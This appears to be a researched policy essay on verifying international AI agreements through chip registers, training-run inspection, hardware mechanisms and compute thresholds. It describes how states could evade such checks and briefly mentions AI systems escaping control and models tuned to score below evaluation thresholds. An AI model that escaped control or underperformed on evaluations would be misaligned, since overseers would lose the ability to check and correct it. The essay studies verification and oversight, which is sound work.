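# Capability evaluations and compute controls as ways to verify international AI agreements

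## What an AI agreement would have to verify

Verification is any process that gives one party evidence of whether another is keeping an agreed rule. States have used it for decades to check promises about missiles, chemical weapons and nuclear tests. If states agree to limit advanced AI, they will want something similar, because a country that keeps to the limits while its rivals do not may fall behind. Researchers disagree about whether to check the inputs, by counting specialised chips and auditing the work those chips do, or the output, by testing what finished AI models can do.

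An AI model is a very large set of numbers, called weights. A developer sets the weights by training the model, which means feeding data through it and repeatedly adjusting the numbers until its output is good enough. Running the finished model to answer a question or carry out a task is called inference. Training and inference both require compute, which means both the computing work and the chips that do it. Engineers measure the work in single arithmetic operations, or FLOP. Ten thousand AI chips that can each perform 10^15 operations a second, running at 40% of that rate for a hundred days, perform about 3.5 × 10^25 operations. A capability evaluation is a test of what a model can do, for instance whether it can help a novice build a biological weapon or break into a computer network.

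### Limits, claims and evidence

An inspector cannot check a promise to develop AI safely, so the parties first have to turn it into a specific limit, such as "no training run above 10^26 operations". The state that must show compliance, the prover, then makes a claim that would be false if it had exceeded the limit, for example that its data centres ran no larger job between January and June. The verifier, which may be another state or an international body, asks for evidence such as chip inventories, electricity records or logs of the training run. *Verification for International AI Governance* (Harack, Trager and colleagues, 2025) leaves aside agreements about beliefs and intentions, because a state could breach them without leaving a trace that others could observe.

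For rules on large-scale AI, Baker, Kulp and colleagues (2025), in *Verifying International Agreements on AI*, break compliance into four claims:

- The models and outputs that the state has declared came about in the way it says.
- Those models have the required properties, such as a passing result on an agreed evaluation.
- The state has accounted for all the work done in its known data centres.
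- It has no hidden data centres, and no large scattered collection of chips.

If all four claims are true, the state has complied. A state that wants to cheat needs to make only one of them false, and will pick the one where the verifier is least likely to notice. If the chances of detection are p1 to p4, the chance of catching such a state is the smallest of the four, however high the others are. (Baker and colleagues note an exception for small violations spread over several claims, which can add up.) A regime with excellent model tests but poor chip accounting is therefore a poor one, because a state can submit a harmless model for testing and train the dangerous one somewhere else.

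Claims about what a state has not done are the hardest to support. No number of clean inspections can prove the fourth claim, because a single hidden data centre would refute it. Harack and colleagues call this an asymmetric burden of proof.

### A cap, a warning or a standard

How much this asymmetry hurts depends on what the states have agreed to.

A ban or cap stops AI development beyond a set limit. Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025), at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, propose an agreement in which a coalition led by the United States and China would restrict dangerous research and the scale of AI training, to prevent the premature development of superintelligence. Verifying such an agreement requires evidence that nobody it covers has exceeded the limit anywhere. That means tracking every large stock of chips, including undeclared ones, since a single successful violation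 could defeat the agreement's purpose.

An early-warning pact would let AI development continue as long as it doesn't take the other side by surprise. Daley (2026), in *Proving the Negative*, describes a version in which Washington and Beijing declare in advance any training run above a set amount of compute and let the other side monitor it. Daley calls this a weaker bargain than a cap and thinks it plausible while neither side is sure that a temporary lead would last. Monitors would have to detect runs quickly, because finding one after the model has been trained and copied gives no warning. A looser pact might cover only incidents, such as an AI system escaping control. Compliance would be harder to check, because a state that reports no incidents may not have had any. Wagman (2026), in *The U.S. and China will never trust each other on AI*, would combine shared warning signs with enforceable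 brakes, which would bring the pact closer to a cap.

A shared safety standard allows a model under certain conditions. For example, states might agree to deploy powerful models widely only after evaluating their risks. Verifying this would take a test result for the particular model and some proof that the model in use is the one that was tested. *AI Verification is needed for the US & China to pace AI development*, by Amodo, a group building verification tools, lists this kind of claim among those the group might check. Inspectors can test public products without help, but as Baker and colleagues point out, they would miss models that a company or an army uses only in-house.

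### The diplomacy of late 2026

People inside the industry have called for something like a cap. In July 2026, 1,171 employees of leading AI companies signed *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), including Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, and OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki. (The Institute for Progress, a think tank, puts the number at over 1,300.) The signatories believe that AI may soon automate AI research, and that progress could then become too fast for anyone to understand or control the results. They asked the US government to support an international effort to develop the tools that would make a slowdown possible, but they did not ask for an immediate slowdown.

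Governments are discussing less ambitious measures. On 20 September, US Treasury secretary Scott Bessent announced that Washington had proposed to Beijing a notification system for AI incidents that threaten national security. He did not explain how it would work, and said the next meeting might follow in two months (Lim and Kok, 2026, *Despite trust deficit, US and China explore alert system for AI safety*). Sun Chenghao of Tsinghua University told Lim and Kok that such a system would not require the two sides to trust each other first. The record of earlier hotlines is discouraging. In 1999, US officials could not reach their Chinese counterparts after American planes bombed the Chinese embassy in Belgrade.

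Two days after Bessent spoke, President Trump told the UN General Assembly that the United States "rejects" any global attempt to regulate AI. The next day, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, asked the Security Council for international standards and fast incident reporting, according to ABC News's *OpenAI, Anthropic CEOs at UN call for global cooperation on AI* (2026). Trump's position leaves room for a two-country alert system but little room for a multilateral standard. Britain still wants one, and the UK Prime Minister's Office announced in *We need to draw a line in the sand* (November 2026) that the country would use its 2027 G20 presidency to seek a "Manchester Compact" covering human oversight, disclosure of risks and incidents, independent checks and beneficial use.

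### Capability or quantity

Whichever kind of agreement they choose, negotiators will find it hard to decide where to set its limits, because they are worried about dangerous capabilities but can count only chips and computing operations.

The UN Scientific Advisory Board, in *Verification of Frontier AI* (2025), judges that current techniques for looking inside a model cannot reliably verify its workings to an outsider. Compute is easier to verify because large clusters take up space and draw power, chips cannot be copied like files, and one company, TSMC, makes about 90% of the most advanced AI chips. According to *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025), states might ideally approve each dangerous project based on a safety case, a reasoned argument that the system is safe. Because AI safety is too poorly understood for that, the paper uses thresholds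 on training compute as a proxy.

Nuclear arms control faced a similar problem. The first strategic arms accord, in 1972, froze the number of American and Soviet launchers for long-range missiles. Satellite photographs could show missile silos, but not how many warheads each missile carried. The United States kept its 1,054 land-based launchers and fitted 550 of them with a new missile that carried three warheads, which took the land-based force past 2,000 warheads without breaching the freeze. In the 1991 START treaty, the two sides partly solved this problem by assigning a number of warheads to each type of missile and sending inspectors to check.

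Chips resemble the silos, and better algorithms resemble the extra warheads, because they let the same hardware deliver more. But a fixed number of warheads per missile made sense because a missile can lift only so much. Nobody knows of a comparable limit on how much capability an algorithm can get from each computing operation.

The National Institute for Public Policy (2026) makes a more basic objection. It calls applying count-and-cap arms control to AI a category error, because AI is a general-purpose technology and states compete over it by building up chips, factories, talent and energy. This seems to be a problem for negotiating limits rather than for counting. Chips can be counted as missile silos were, whatever their owners use them for. But a state that caps its chips also caps part of its economy, which was not true of silos because they had no civilian use.

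An agreement could instead limit capability directly. Researchers at Uppsala University (2026) interpret the arms-control record as supporting capability-based AI rules, though most feasibly with light checking, such as monitoring duties, rather than intrusive inspection. The parties would still be limiting a test score, however. Baker and colleagues note that even if a verifier establishes that a model took fewer than X operations to train, or scored below Y on an evaluation, somebody still has to show that X or Y tracks the danger. The score is a closer proxy for danger than the operation count, but it is easier to fake.

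### How much doubt is tolerable

No verification method will remove all doubt, so states have to decide how much to accept. Early in 1963 the Soviet Union offered three on-site inspections a year to police a ban on all nuclear tests, and the United States wanted seven. The inspections mattered because seismologists could not always tell an underground test from an earthquake. According to Daley, both numbers came from political judgments about how much uncertainty a government should accept, rather than from seismology. The talks failed to produce a complete ban, and the treaty signed later that year left out underground tests, the only category that needed intrusive checking.

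A little algebra shows where the judgment comes in. Harack and colleagues compare the situation to a repeated prisoner's dilemma, a game in which both players do better if both cooperate, yet each is tempted to cheat. Take the simplest version, where one detected violation ends the agreement for good. Let g be what a state gains each year by cheating undetected, v what it loses each year once the agreement has collapsed, d the weight it puts on next year relative to this one, and p the yearly chance that the other side catches it. Keeping the agreement pays only if

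p ≥ ((1 − d) / d) × (g / v)

If d is 0.9 and g is twice v, inspectors need a 22% chance of catching a cheat each year. If g is ten times v, the required chance is 111%, so no verification would be enough. Two governments can agree about every instrument and still disagree about g. For AI, that disagreement could be very large, because nobody knows whether a lead would be brief or decisive. Daley accepts that if a lead is decisive, the leader has little reason to join even a warning pact.

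States have tolerated very different amounts of doubt about compliance. They spent decades on the verification problem before agreeing to the Chemical Weapons Convention, but accepted the Biological Weapons Convention without any verification protocol. Harack and colleagues suggest this was partly because the great powers doubted that secret violations would seriously threaten them. Uppsala University (2026) found that nearly 40% of arms control agreements have no oversight at all. An AI treaty without verification would therefore have many precedents, but hardly any among agreements whose secret breach could shift the balance of power.

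### Assurance and secrets

More inspection would reduce the doubt, but states resist it because the access that lets a rival confirm compliance also lets the rival learn things it could use in a war. The political scientists Andrew Coe and Jane Vaynman make this problem central to their explanation of why arms control is so rare. Saddam Hussein, for example, obstructed UN weapons inspectors partly because he feared they would expose the workings of Iraq's security apparatus.

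The trade-off between verification and secrecy is mild for missile silos, which are large, fixed and easy to recognise from above, but severe for biotechnology, where the same fermenter can make beer, vaccines or a weapon. To find out which, an inspector must examine a business full of trade secrets. Daley places AI data centres between the two. They are visible from outside, but one cluster may serve a commercial product and an intelligence agency on the same day. A monitor who checks how much training took place may also learn how fast the country can mobilise its chips and where its bottlenecks are.

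Daley doubts that better monitoring technology would make agreement easier. AI tools that detect a forbidden training run can also draw military conclusions from innocent-looking compliance data. If the inspected state fears this, it shares less data. The other side then becomes less sure of compliance and demands more, so better monitoring can make agreement harder. *Nuclear Arms Control Verification* (2023) is more hopeful. It argues that, with preparation, the foreseeable problems of verifying AI chips would be no greater than those nuclear arms controllers managed successfully. That preparation includes developing ways to verify hardware without revealing what it is used for, so both accounts depend on solving the same open engineering problem. Daley proposes designing monitoring channels that reveal whether a state is complying and as little else as possible. Researchers have tried this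 in six narrow verification tasks, but nobody has shown that it would work across a whole regime against a hostile state.

### Inspectors, proofs and hardware

Chinese and Western researchers wrote *US-China Verification of Frontier AI* (Shih, Song and colleagues, 2026) together for the Safe AI Forum. The paper distinguishes oversight-based, proof-based and infrastructure-based verification, and treats them as complementary. These categories fit, at least roughly, the methods that other researchers describe.

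Oversight relies on auditors, inspectors, staff who agree to interviews, and whistleblowers. It can support both evaluations and compute controls, since an auditor can watch a model being tested or count the chips in a data centre. It needs little new technology, but it exposes more sensitive information than other verification methods. A whistleblower scheme works only if someone inside knows of the violation and is willing to report it.

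Cryptography can let one party run agreed code on its private data and prove to the other that the result is genuine without revealing the data, as an article in Lawfare explains. A developer could use this to show that a model passed an evaluation while keeping the weights secret. In *Safety of AI needs proof, not promises*, Dong, of Tsinghua University, argues for pre-release testing backed by such cryptographic evidence. Proofs can also support compute controls by confirming that a declared training run used the code and data its developer claims, but they cannot reveal an undeclared cluster.

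Infrastructure means the chips, the equipment around them and the buildings they sit in. It is naturally suited to compute control, since power meters and devices on the cables between chips can show whether the work in a data centre matches what the operator declared. It can also be used for evaluations. The UN Scientific Advisory Board describes neutral data centres that rival states would build and guard jointly, where one side could run its secret test on the other's secret model. The newest chips have some of the necessary features, though the Board does not expect them to withstand every state-level attack.

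Experts disagree about how soon any of this could work between rivals. Harack and colleagues judge that states could not verify rules on data-centre computing today but could after about five years of serious effort. The Board collected expert estimates on hardware-based checking. The optimists thought that two years and tens of millions of dollars would bring it to production at scale, while the pessimists thought it could not be done at all.

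## Checking chips and training runs

The case for checking inputs rests on the physical nature of chips. Sastry, Heim and colleagues (2024) argue in *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* that four properties make compute easier to govern than data, algorithms or talent.

Large clusters of AI chips are detectable because they use so much power. Twenty thousand H100s, the Nvidia model that was the most widely used AI chip in 2023 and 2024, draw more than 25 megawatts even before networking, storage and cooling. Chips are also excludable, because whoever holds one can stop others from using it, which is not possible with a published algorithm. The US government tried in the 1970s to restrict access to the RSA encryption method and failed. Compute is quantifiable, since an inspector can count chips and look up how many operations each performs per second. Few companies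 can produce AI chips, and one of them, TSMC, depends on extreme ultraviolet lithography machines that only ASML makes.

Sastry and colleagues rate a finished model as hard to detect and quantify. It is a file that a thief can copy and run on a few dozen chips, so they think rules on using models will not be enough without rules on developing them.

They also concede that a data centre might be underground or inside a factory, and that a satellite image of one does not show what its chips are computing. A treaty therefore needs more than the four properties. Inspectors must also be able to account for the chips and check their use without exposing secrets, and they must be able to detect a large training run even if it is spread over many sites.

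### Shavit's inspection scheme

Shavit (2023), in *What does it take to catch a Chinchilla?*, sets out a scheme meant to work even against a government's own hackers. (Chinchilla is a language model from 2022.)

The scheme begins at the factory, where an international body records each chip's serial number and first owner. Owners report later sales. As of 2023, fewer than two dozen plants in the world could make chips at the necessary level.

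A large model does not fit on one chip, so during training each chip holds a slice of the weights. At random moments, the chip's built-in software, or firmware, briefly pauses training, copies the slice to the owner's storage and computes a hash of it, a short code that identifies the data without revealing it. The firmware stores the hash where the owner cannot alter it. If the snapshots came at predictable times, a cheating owner could load innocuous weights just before each one.

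The owner must also keep a training transcript containing the training data in order, the settings, and full copies of the weights saved along the way. For every hash, the owner must supply a transcript that leads to the matching slice. Repeating the whole training run would take as much computing as the original, so inspectors repeat only selected stretches. They start from one saved copy of the weights and check that the result is close to the next one. They use a cluster that both sides trust and that has no outside connection, and they learn only whether the transcript passed.

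Finally, inspectors pick chips at random by serial number and examine them on site or at a neutral location. They confirm that the owner still has the chip, read its hashes and look for tampering. Shavit accepts that an owner with unlimited access to a chip could defeat its defences, but expects most such attacks to leave damage that an inspector would notice.

Because the transcript includes the finished weights, the scheme can enforce more than limits on the amount of training computation. Shavit's list of possible rules covers the training data, the training method and the model's scores on benchmarks, which are standard tests of ability. One example would bar a model that has had more than X operations of a certain kind of training from scoring above Y on benchmark Z. A regime based on checking chips could therefore enforce a capability limit if the parties had a test they trusted.

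### How many chips to inspect

Suppose inspectors examine s chips from one owner in every monitoring period. To catch a forbidden run with probability p, they need

s ≥ [ln(1 − p) / ln(1 − (H / (a × T × C)) × (1 − e^(−f × T_m)))] × (T_m / T)

where

- H is the size of the run in FLOP
- a is the number of operations one chip performs per day
- T is the length of the run in days
- C is the number of chips the owner has
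- f is the average number of snapshots each chip saves per day
- T_m is the length of the monitoring period in days.

The fraction H / (a × T) is the smallest number of chips that could finish the run in time. Dividing it by C gives the chance that a randomly chosen chip took part. The expression with e is the chance that a participating chip saved at least one snapshot during the period.

Take a run of 9.9 × 10^24 FLOP and an owner with 100,000 H100s. The run and the monitoring period both last 30 days, each chip saves 0.1 snapshots a day, and the inspectors want a 90% chance of detection. An H100 performs about 8.64 × 10^19 operations a day, so the run needs at least 3,819 chips, or 3.8% of the stock. About 95% of those will hold a snapshot. Each inspection therefore has a 3.6% chance of producing evidence, and the inspectors need about 62 a month, or 760 a year. (Shavit's table gives 771,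 apparently because it uses an approximation for the logarithm.)

Snapshots from a training run's first H operations don't prove a violation, since the owner might have stopped there. The guarantee therefore covers only runs of at least twice H. To catch smaller runs, inspectors must use half the limit as H in the formula, which roughly doubles their work.

Changing the number of chips does little to help a cheater avoid detection. Using fewer chips for longer gives inspectors more rounds of inspection, so it lowers the chance of detection by only less than 5%. Using more chips for a shorter time raises the chance of detection.

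Several companies or countries could each contribute a few chips to a joint run, so Shavit also considers treating the whole world as one owner. If the world had ten million chips, each three times as fast as an H100, catching a run of about 10^25 FLOP would take some 232,000 inspections a year. That would require 232 inspectors doing 1,000 inspections each, compared with the 280 inspectors the International Atomic Energy Agency had in 2021.

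That estimate assumes computing power equal to 30 million H100s. The real stock was about 20 million H100-equivalents at the end of 2025, according to Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026). Checking that much would take 154 inspectors. But the stock tripled during 2025, and Epoch AI expects similar growth in 2026. Another tripling would require 463 inspectors, or about 46 if the limit were 10^26 FLOP rather than 10^25. These numbers are small for a treaty of this importance, so a shortage of inspectors is unlikely to stop it.

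The formula's assumptions are harder to meet. C must be correct, every chip must keep honest logs, and nobody must be able to forge a transcript. Researchers have already fooled an earlier version of the transcript check, which companies could use to prove that they had trained a model. Shavit's version has to resist a stronger opponent, who knows the true transcript and may be willing to spend more on a forgery than on the training. Owners could be required to commit to their data and settings before training starts, when they cannot know what the snapshots will contain. Inspectors could also keep some of their tests secret. Neither measure guarantees that a transcript is genuine, and Shavit leaves the problem open.

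AI chips also run climate models and other scientific work, and the firmware cannot reliably distinguish this work from AI training. Until it can, Shavit would exempt some chips, and the guarantee would cover only the chips that an owner lets inspectors monitor.

### Accounting for the chips

A small hidden stock of chips would be enough to break a treaty. Nobody inspects hidden chips, so their owner can train slowly. About 8,000 H100s, or 0.04% of the world's chip stock at the end of 2025, perform 10^26 operations in a year when running at 40% of their top speed.

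Published sales figures are far too rough to reveal such a gap. Most of the ranges in Epoch AI's *AI Chip Sales* extend to about one and a half times the central estimate. A register of serial numbers would work much better. Suppose it lists 20 million chips, and 8,000 are not at their listed locations. An inspector who asks to see 5,800 chips chosen at random has a 90% chance of picking at least one of the missing ones. The owner could claim that one chip broke, but making the same claim for all 8,000 would attract an investigation. Concentrated ownership also helps. Epoch AI found that Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle held 71% of AI compute at the end of 2025.

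The main difficulty is with chips that never entered the register. Shavit noted in 2023 that companies had already sold hundreds of thousands of AI chips, and that governments might be unable to find some of them. The stock is much larger now, and no such register exists.

Smuggling can quickly make chips hard to track. The United States restricts sales of advanced AI chips to China. On 3 December 2026, Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, told the Senate Banking Committee, "I do believe that computers are being smuggled with our chips in it" (Mollman, 2026, *Jensen Huang meets Senate scrutiny over AI and national security*). He said Nvidia had complied with the export rules and blamed a "very complicated" supply chain (The Straits Times, 2026, *Nvidia chief Jensen Huang acknowledges chip smuggling in bruising Senate grilling*). Nvidia's Fleet Intelligence tool helps detect smuggling,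 but Huang conceded in written testimony that no company could stop it alone (*Statement of Jensen Huang*, 2026). Senators also asked how many chips had reached China. McGuire (2026) discusses the questions that the hearing left unanswered in *After Jensen Huang's Testimony, Can Washington Stop AI Chip Smuggling?*

This weakens the argument from a concentrated supply chain, because only production is concentrated, not distribution. The world's leading chip designer cannot vouch for where its products end up. Mollman reports that lawmakers are also worried about Chinese companies using chips located abroad over the internet. Every chip could then be in its registered location, and only a check on its use would reveal the remote access.

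Export controls are a poor model for a treaty because they are one-sided. The buyer has not agreed to anything, including declaring its chips or admitting inspectors, so the seller has to work out from sales records where the chips went. Under a treaty, both sides would declare their stocks, inspectors could demand to see any declared chip, and a single undeclared chip would be evidence of a breach. A treaty might also shrink the black market. Shavit suggests that if China could prove it was using chips only for agreed purposes, the United States might be able to lift some of its restrictions.

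Under a treaty, Beijing would have to declare the chips already smuggled into China in breach of American law, and Washington would have no reliable sales records to check the declaration against. An amnesty would make it easier for Beijing to declare them honestly but wouldn't help inspectors detect a false declaration. China also has its own chip designers, such as Huawei, so inspectors would need access to Chinese factories as well as to TSMC. The initial inventory seems to me the weakest point in the accounting, and each year of unregistered sales makes it harder to compile.

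### Checking use without exposing secrets

Shavit's firmware is one of several ways to check what chips are doing, and the table compares some others. The estimates for network recorders and new chip functions come from Harack and colleagues, and the rest from *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, which the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) published in late 2024.

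| Method | What it needs | How ready it is |
|---|---|---|
| Inspectors and cameras | Access to data centres | Could start immediately |
| Location checks | A secret key that the chip's owner cannot extract | Need better protection against tampering |
| Bandwidth limits | Access to the cluster, but not to its code | Likely to need only minor changes to existing technology |
| FlexHEG | A secure processor beside the AI chip, in a tamper-detecting case | Under two years to design and test one version |
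| Network recorders | Devices on the data centre's network, plus a neutral data centre | Perhaps months for the devices, a few years for a full system |
| New functions inside the chip | Help from chipmakers such as Nvidia and Huawei | Several years |

A location check times how long a chip takes to answer signals from servers around the world. No signal travels faster than light, so a chip that replies within two milliseconds must be within 300 kilometres of the server. The chip signs its reply with a secret key. If the owner extracts the key, another device can answer from the approved location while the chip works elsewhere. In its report, which draws on work from the think tanks CNAS and RAND, MIRI expects such checks to need stronger chip security than exists today.

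Bandwidth limits rely on a difference between training and inference. Chips that train a model together have to exchange updates to its weights, which for a large model means enormous amounts of data, whereas a chip that answers a user's question sends out only text. An inspector could therefore allow fast connections within a group of, say, 128 chips but let very little data in or out of the group. RAND researchers had discussed the idea earlier. Such a limit reveals very little about the owner's work, but training methods that need less communication would make it less effective.

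In a flexible hardware-enabled guarantee (FlexHEG), a second processor sits beside the AI chip and can save snapshots of the memory or control which other chips the AI chip can connect to. If someone opens the case, FlexHEG destroys the chip. FlexHEG could provide the logs that Shavit's scheme needs without relying on the AI chip's own firmware, and engineers could fit it to existing chips. As of March 2026, MIRI's *Summary* still described tamper-proof chips as a target for research.

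Harack and colleagues at Oxford prefer to put the new hardware in a data centre's networking equipment, where recorders would produce a cryptographic commitment, much like Shavit's hash, for all the data that passes through. The owner would keep the data and later bring the part needed for the computations under review to a neutral data centre like the one the UN Scientific Advisory Board describes. Computers there would confirm that the data matches the commitments, run the verifier's tests on it, and release only the results.

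Both sides could trust a network recorder more easily than a new chip function. Nobody can check the full structure of a finished advanced chip without destroying it, so China would have to trust an American-designed monitor without being able to verify it. A network recorder can use older and simpler chips, which the two sides could inspect or even manufacture together. But inspectors would have to make sure no cable bypassed the recorders, and Harack and colleagues say the difficulty and cost of using them at scale are still unknown.

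The Oxford report also describes a version that relies on confidential computing, a feature of some current AI chips that lets them run approved code on data without exposing the data. In *AI Verification*, the report's lead author, Harack (2026), thinks this is probably good enough for commercial models but, like the UN board, does not count on it against a determined great power.

Shavit's scheme and the Oxford designs both need a facility where a state is willing to bring its most valuable models and whose results a rival will believe. Shavit adds that each type of chip may need its own trusted cluster, since different hardware gives slightly different results. If American developers train on Nvidia chips and Chinese developers on Huawei's, the two governments would have to agree on a cluster for each. Nobody has yet built such a facility for rival states. Until someone does, checking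 how chips are used will mean either giving inspectors more access or accepting cruder evidence, such as bandwidth and power use.

### Spreading a run across many sites

The 8,000 chips in the earlier example would together draw about 10 megawatts. Split among twenty sites, they would draw about half a megawatt at each, roughly as much as 400 American homes. Satellites and electricity records would be of little use for finding sites that small.

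It is less clear whether a developer could train a leading model this way, because the chips would have to exchange data over much slower connections than they have inside one building. To test their proposals under bad conditions, Harack and colleagues assume that training across many sites will work with little loss of efficiency. If that assumption holds, an agreement will have to cover small data centres as well as large ones. The MIRI report reaches a similar conclusion, warning that several sites with perhaps 5,000 chips each could take part in one large run, and that a ban on large runs would encourage states to try this.

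MIRI proposes tracking chips rather than data centres, because the chip supply chain is narrow and a data centre can be anywhere. Shavit's formula, which has no term for location, shows why this works for registered chips. A chip in a warehouse in Gansu is as likely to be inspected as one in a giant data centre in Virginia, and spreading a run over twenty sites does not reduce the number of chips that hold evidence of it.

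A cheater would therefore have to use chips outside the register. These could be smuggled or undeclared AI chips, or the graphics cards in gaming computers. Harack and colleagues note that the best gaming cards are nearly as capable as AI chips. Their main weakness is that they exchange data with other chips slowly. According to Shavit, an H100 can exchange 900 gigabytes a second with other chips, while a leading gaming card can exchange 64. Researchers have found ways to train models over slow connections, but these add substantial time and expense.

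States could restrict the most powerful gaming cards or have manufacturers limit their use for AI. But Shavit rules out monitoring people's personal computers on ethical grounds, and few governments would want to sign a treaty that required it. Some hardware will always remain unmonitored, so inspectors will miss any training run small enough to fit on it, and those runs will produce more capable models as algorithms improve.

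## Whether a limit on compute still limits capability

Even if inspectors could find every chip and audit every large training run, a cap on compute would limit what models can do only while compute and capability stay closely related.

Heim and Koessler (2024), in *Training Compute Thresholds*, describe a chain of correlations between training compute and risk. Models trained with more compute make smaller errors in predicting text, a pattern known as a scaling law. Smaller errors tend to go with better performance on practical tasks, and a more capable model can usually do more harm. None of these correlations is perfect, so Heim and Koessler call training compute a "very crude proxy for risk".

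### Hooker's critique and the filter reply

Hooker (2024), in *On the Limitations of Compute Thresholds as a Governance Strategy*, argues that compute is too crude a proxy for capability to be used the way governments have used it. Small models keep overtaking large ones. Llama-3 8B, which has 8 billion weights, does better than Falcon 180B, which has 180 billion. On one public leaderboard, the best scores for models with fewer than 13 billion weights rose from about 39% to 77% in two years, largely because of better data and training methods.

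These comparisons are weaker evidence against compute limits than they look, because a small model trained on far more text can use as much compute as a larger one. Hooker's point about prediction is harder to answer, because nobody can reliably forecast the scale at which a particular ability will appear. No government has explained why it chose 10^25 or 10^26 operations as its threshold. A 2023 US order set a lower threshold, 10^23, for models trained mainly on biological data. One model soon used six times that much compute without seeming clearly more dangerous than its predecessors. A developer could also avoid the lower threshold by keeping biological data under half of the training data.

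Heim and Koessler reply that a compute threshold should serve only as a first filter, to pick out the few models that deserve a closer look. Capability evaluations and risk assessments then determine what precautions each one needs. Compute suits this job because a developer can estimate it before training starts, when there is no model to test. It is also hard to game, because a developer who cuts compute without improving the method gets a worse model. Tuning a model to fall short of a benchmark score, by contrast, may lose the developer very little.

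This is a good defence of thresholds in domestic regulation, but it doesn't apply to a treaty cap. A harmless model caught by a filter only has to be tested, whereas one that exceeds a cap can't be built at all. A dangerous model that stays under the cap faces no further check. Heim and Koessler themselves advise against using compute alone to decide which restrictions apply. Hooker's alternative is no better suited to a cap. It would automatically set the threshold at a fixed percentile of each year's models, so if every model became more dangerous, the threshold would rise with them.

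### What legislators chose

Existing laws mostly use compute as a filter. The EU's AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model poses systemic risk if its training took more than 10^25 operations. The developer must then notify the European Commission, evaluate the model, reduce the risks, report serious incidents and keep the model secure. The Act also allows classification by other technical means, including "indicators and benchmarks" (Fenwick, *Technological Challenges for Regulatory Thresholds of AI Compute*).

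The US order put its main threshold at 10^26. Developers above it had to tell the government about their training plans and share the results of safety tests. President Trump revoked the order in January 2025. California's SB 53, which took effect a year later, also starts at 10^26 and requires the largest developers to publish a safety framework. *Defending Compute Thresholds Against Legal Loopholes* (2025) reports that a group of influential scholars in China has also argued for compute thresholds.

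These laws all allow a company to do a training run of any size if it carries out the duties, several of which involve testing.

Negotiators could not simply copy regulators' compute thresholds into a treaty. *Trends in Frontier AI Model Count* (2025) forecasts that 165 models will have passed 10^25 operations by the end of 2028, and 81 will have passed 10^26. A regulator with limited staff might respond by raising its threshold, but the parties to a cap would need to lower theirs, because better methods get more capability out of each operation.

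### How fast better methods erode a cap

Algorithmic efficiency is how much capability a given amount of compute buys. If the compute needed for a fixed capability falls by a factor of r each year, then after t years a cap of C permits what once took

C × r^t

*The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* quotes an Epoch AI estimate that the compute needed to reach a given level of performance halves about every eight months. At that rate it halves three times in two years, so a cap of 10^25 operations would then allow performance that took 8 × 10^25 operations two years earlier.

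Several recent estimates are higher. Anson Ho reviews them in Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress*, and his best guess is about 10× a year, with an 80% chance that the true figure is between 2× and 50×. The highest estimate, 60× a year, comes from MIRI's *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year*, which gives each capability level a subjective weight.

| Yearly fall in compute needed | Halving time | What a 10^25 cap permits after two years |
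|---|---|---|
| 2× (low end of Ho's range) | 12 months | What once took 4 × 10^25 |
| 2.8× (the older Epoch AI estimate) | 8 months | What once took 8 × 10^25 |
| 10× (Ho's best guess) | 3.6 months | What once took 10^27 |
| 60× (MIRI's high estimate) | 2 months | What once took 3.6 × 10^28 |

To hold capability steady, the parties would have to keep lowering the cap, which makes inspection harder. Under Shavit's scheme, inspectors could police the owner of 100,000 H100s from the previous section with 62 chip inspections a month. If the compute needed for a given capability halves every eight months, they would need about 500 a month after two years. If it falls tenfold a year, they would need about 6,300. The number of hidden chips needed to break a treaty in a year would fall from 8,000 to 1,000 in the slower case and 80 in the faster one.

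The estimates are shaky, as Ho admits. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025) sorts models into bands of similar ability and looks for those that used less compute than any earlier model in the band. That method suggests a rate of tenfold a year, but two statistical methods in the same paper give sixfold and twentyfold. Few companies publish their training compute, so one or two models can change the estimated trend a lot. Some of the calculations also assume that all developers have equally good methods at any given time. The researcher Parker Whitfill has argued that correcting this could make the rate as much as nine times slower. *The Price of Progress* (2025) estimates about threefold a year from the falling price of running open models, which is only indirect evidence about training.

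Researchers also disagree about where the gains come from. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (2025) compares the transformer, the network design behind today's language models, with the older design it replaced. The transformer was 6.3 times as efficient in training runs of 10^15 operations and 26 times as efficient at 3 × 10^16, so its advantage grew with scale. Extrapolating to much larger runs, the paper attributes 88% of the efficiency gains it measures (on a logarithmic scale) to two changes whose benefits grow with scale. If that is right, much of the apparent progress in algorithms came from using more compute, and a cap on compute would prevent some of that progress.

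Ho takes the idea seriously but notes that it rests on extrapolating over five orders of magnitude. It also doesn't explain why models improved over the year before February 2026 without much growth in training compute. Barnett (2025), in *Compute Requirements for Algorithmic Innovation in Frontier AI Models*, finds that developers could have made half of 36 innovations used in two leading models with only eight H100s. Both papers could be right, since those innovations may account for less than half of the gains. But the evidence does not support relying on a cap alone to slow algorithmic progress.

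Ho suspects that better data matters more than better algorithms. One source of better data is distillation, in which a small model learns from the output of a larger one. An early example, DistilBERT, kept 97% of its teacher's ability with 3% of the training compute. A developer could therefore train a large teacher once and produce many students that each stay below a threshold. If a cap applied everywhere, students could learn only from teachers that already existed, so the cap would limit capability more the earlier states agreed to it.

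### More compute at run time

The owner of a finished model can make it more capable by using more compute each time it runs. They can have the model write out a long series of intermediate steps before it answers, as reasoning models do. They can also have it attempt the same problem a hundred times and keep the best attempt. Neither changes the model's weights, so neither adds to the total compute used in training.

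Heim and Koessler cite estimates that improvements made after the main training run can be worth a 5- to 20-fold increase in training compute. A model trained with 10^25 operations might then perform like an unimproved one trained with 2 × 10^26. Epoch AI's *Trends in AI* shows the best score on its capability index rising by 14 points a year since the first reasoning models appeared in September 2024, compared with 6 points a year for models that don't reason in this way. (Reasoning models also get extra training, so run-time compute doesn't explain the whole difference.)

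*Inference Scaling Reshapes AI Governance* (2025) doubts that the gains from run-time compute continue indefinitely. A model of GPT-4's level might waste most of the compute if given 100,000 times as much. The paper still regards run-time compute as a big challenge for thresholds, because counting it toward a threshold would make a model's legal status depend on how people use it, so the same weights could be legal in one product and illegal in another.

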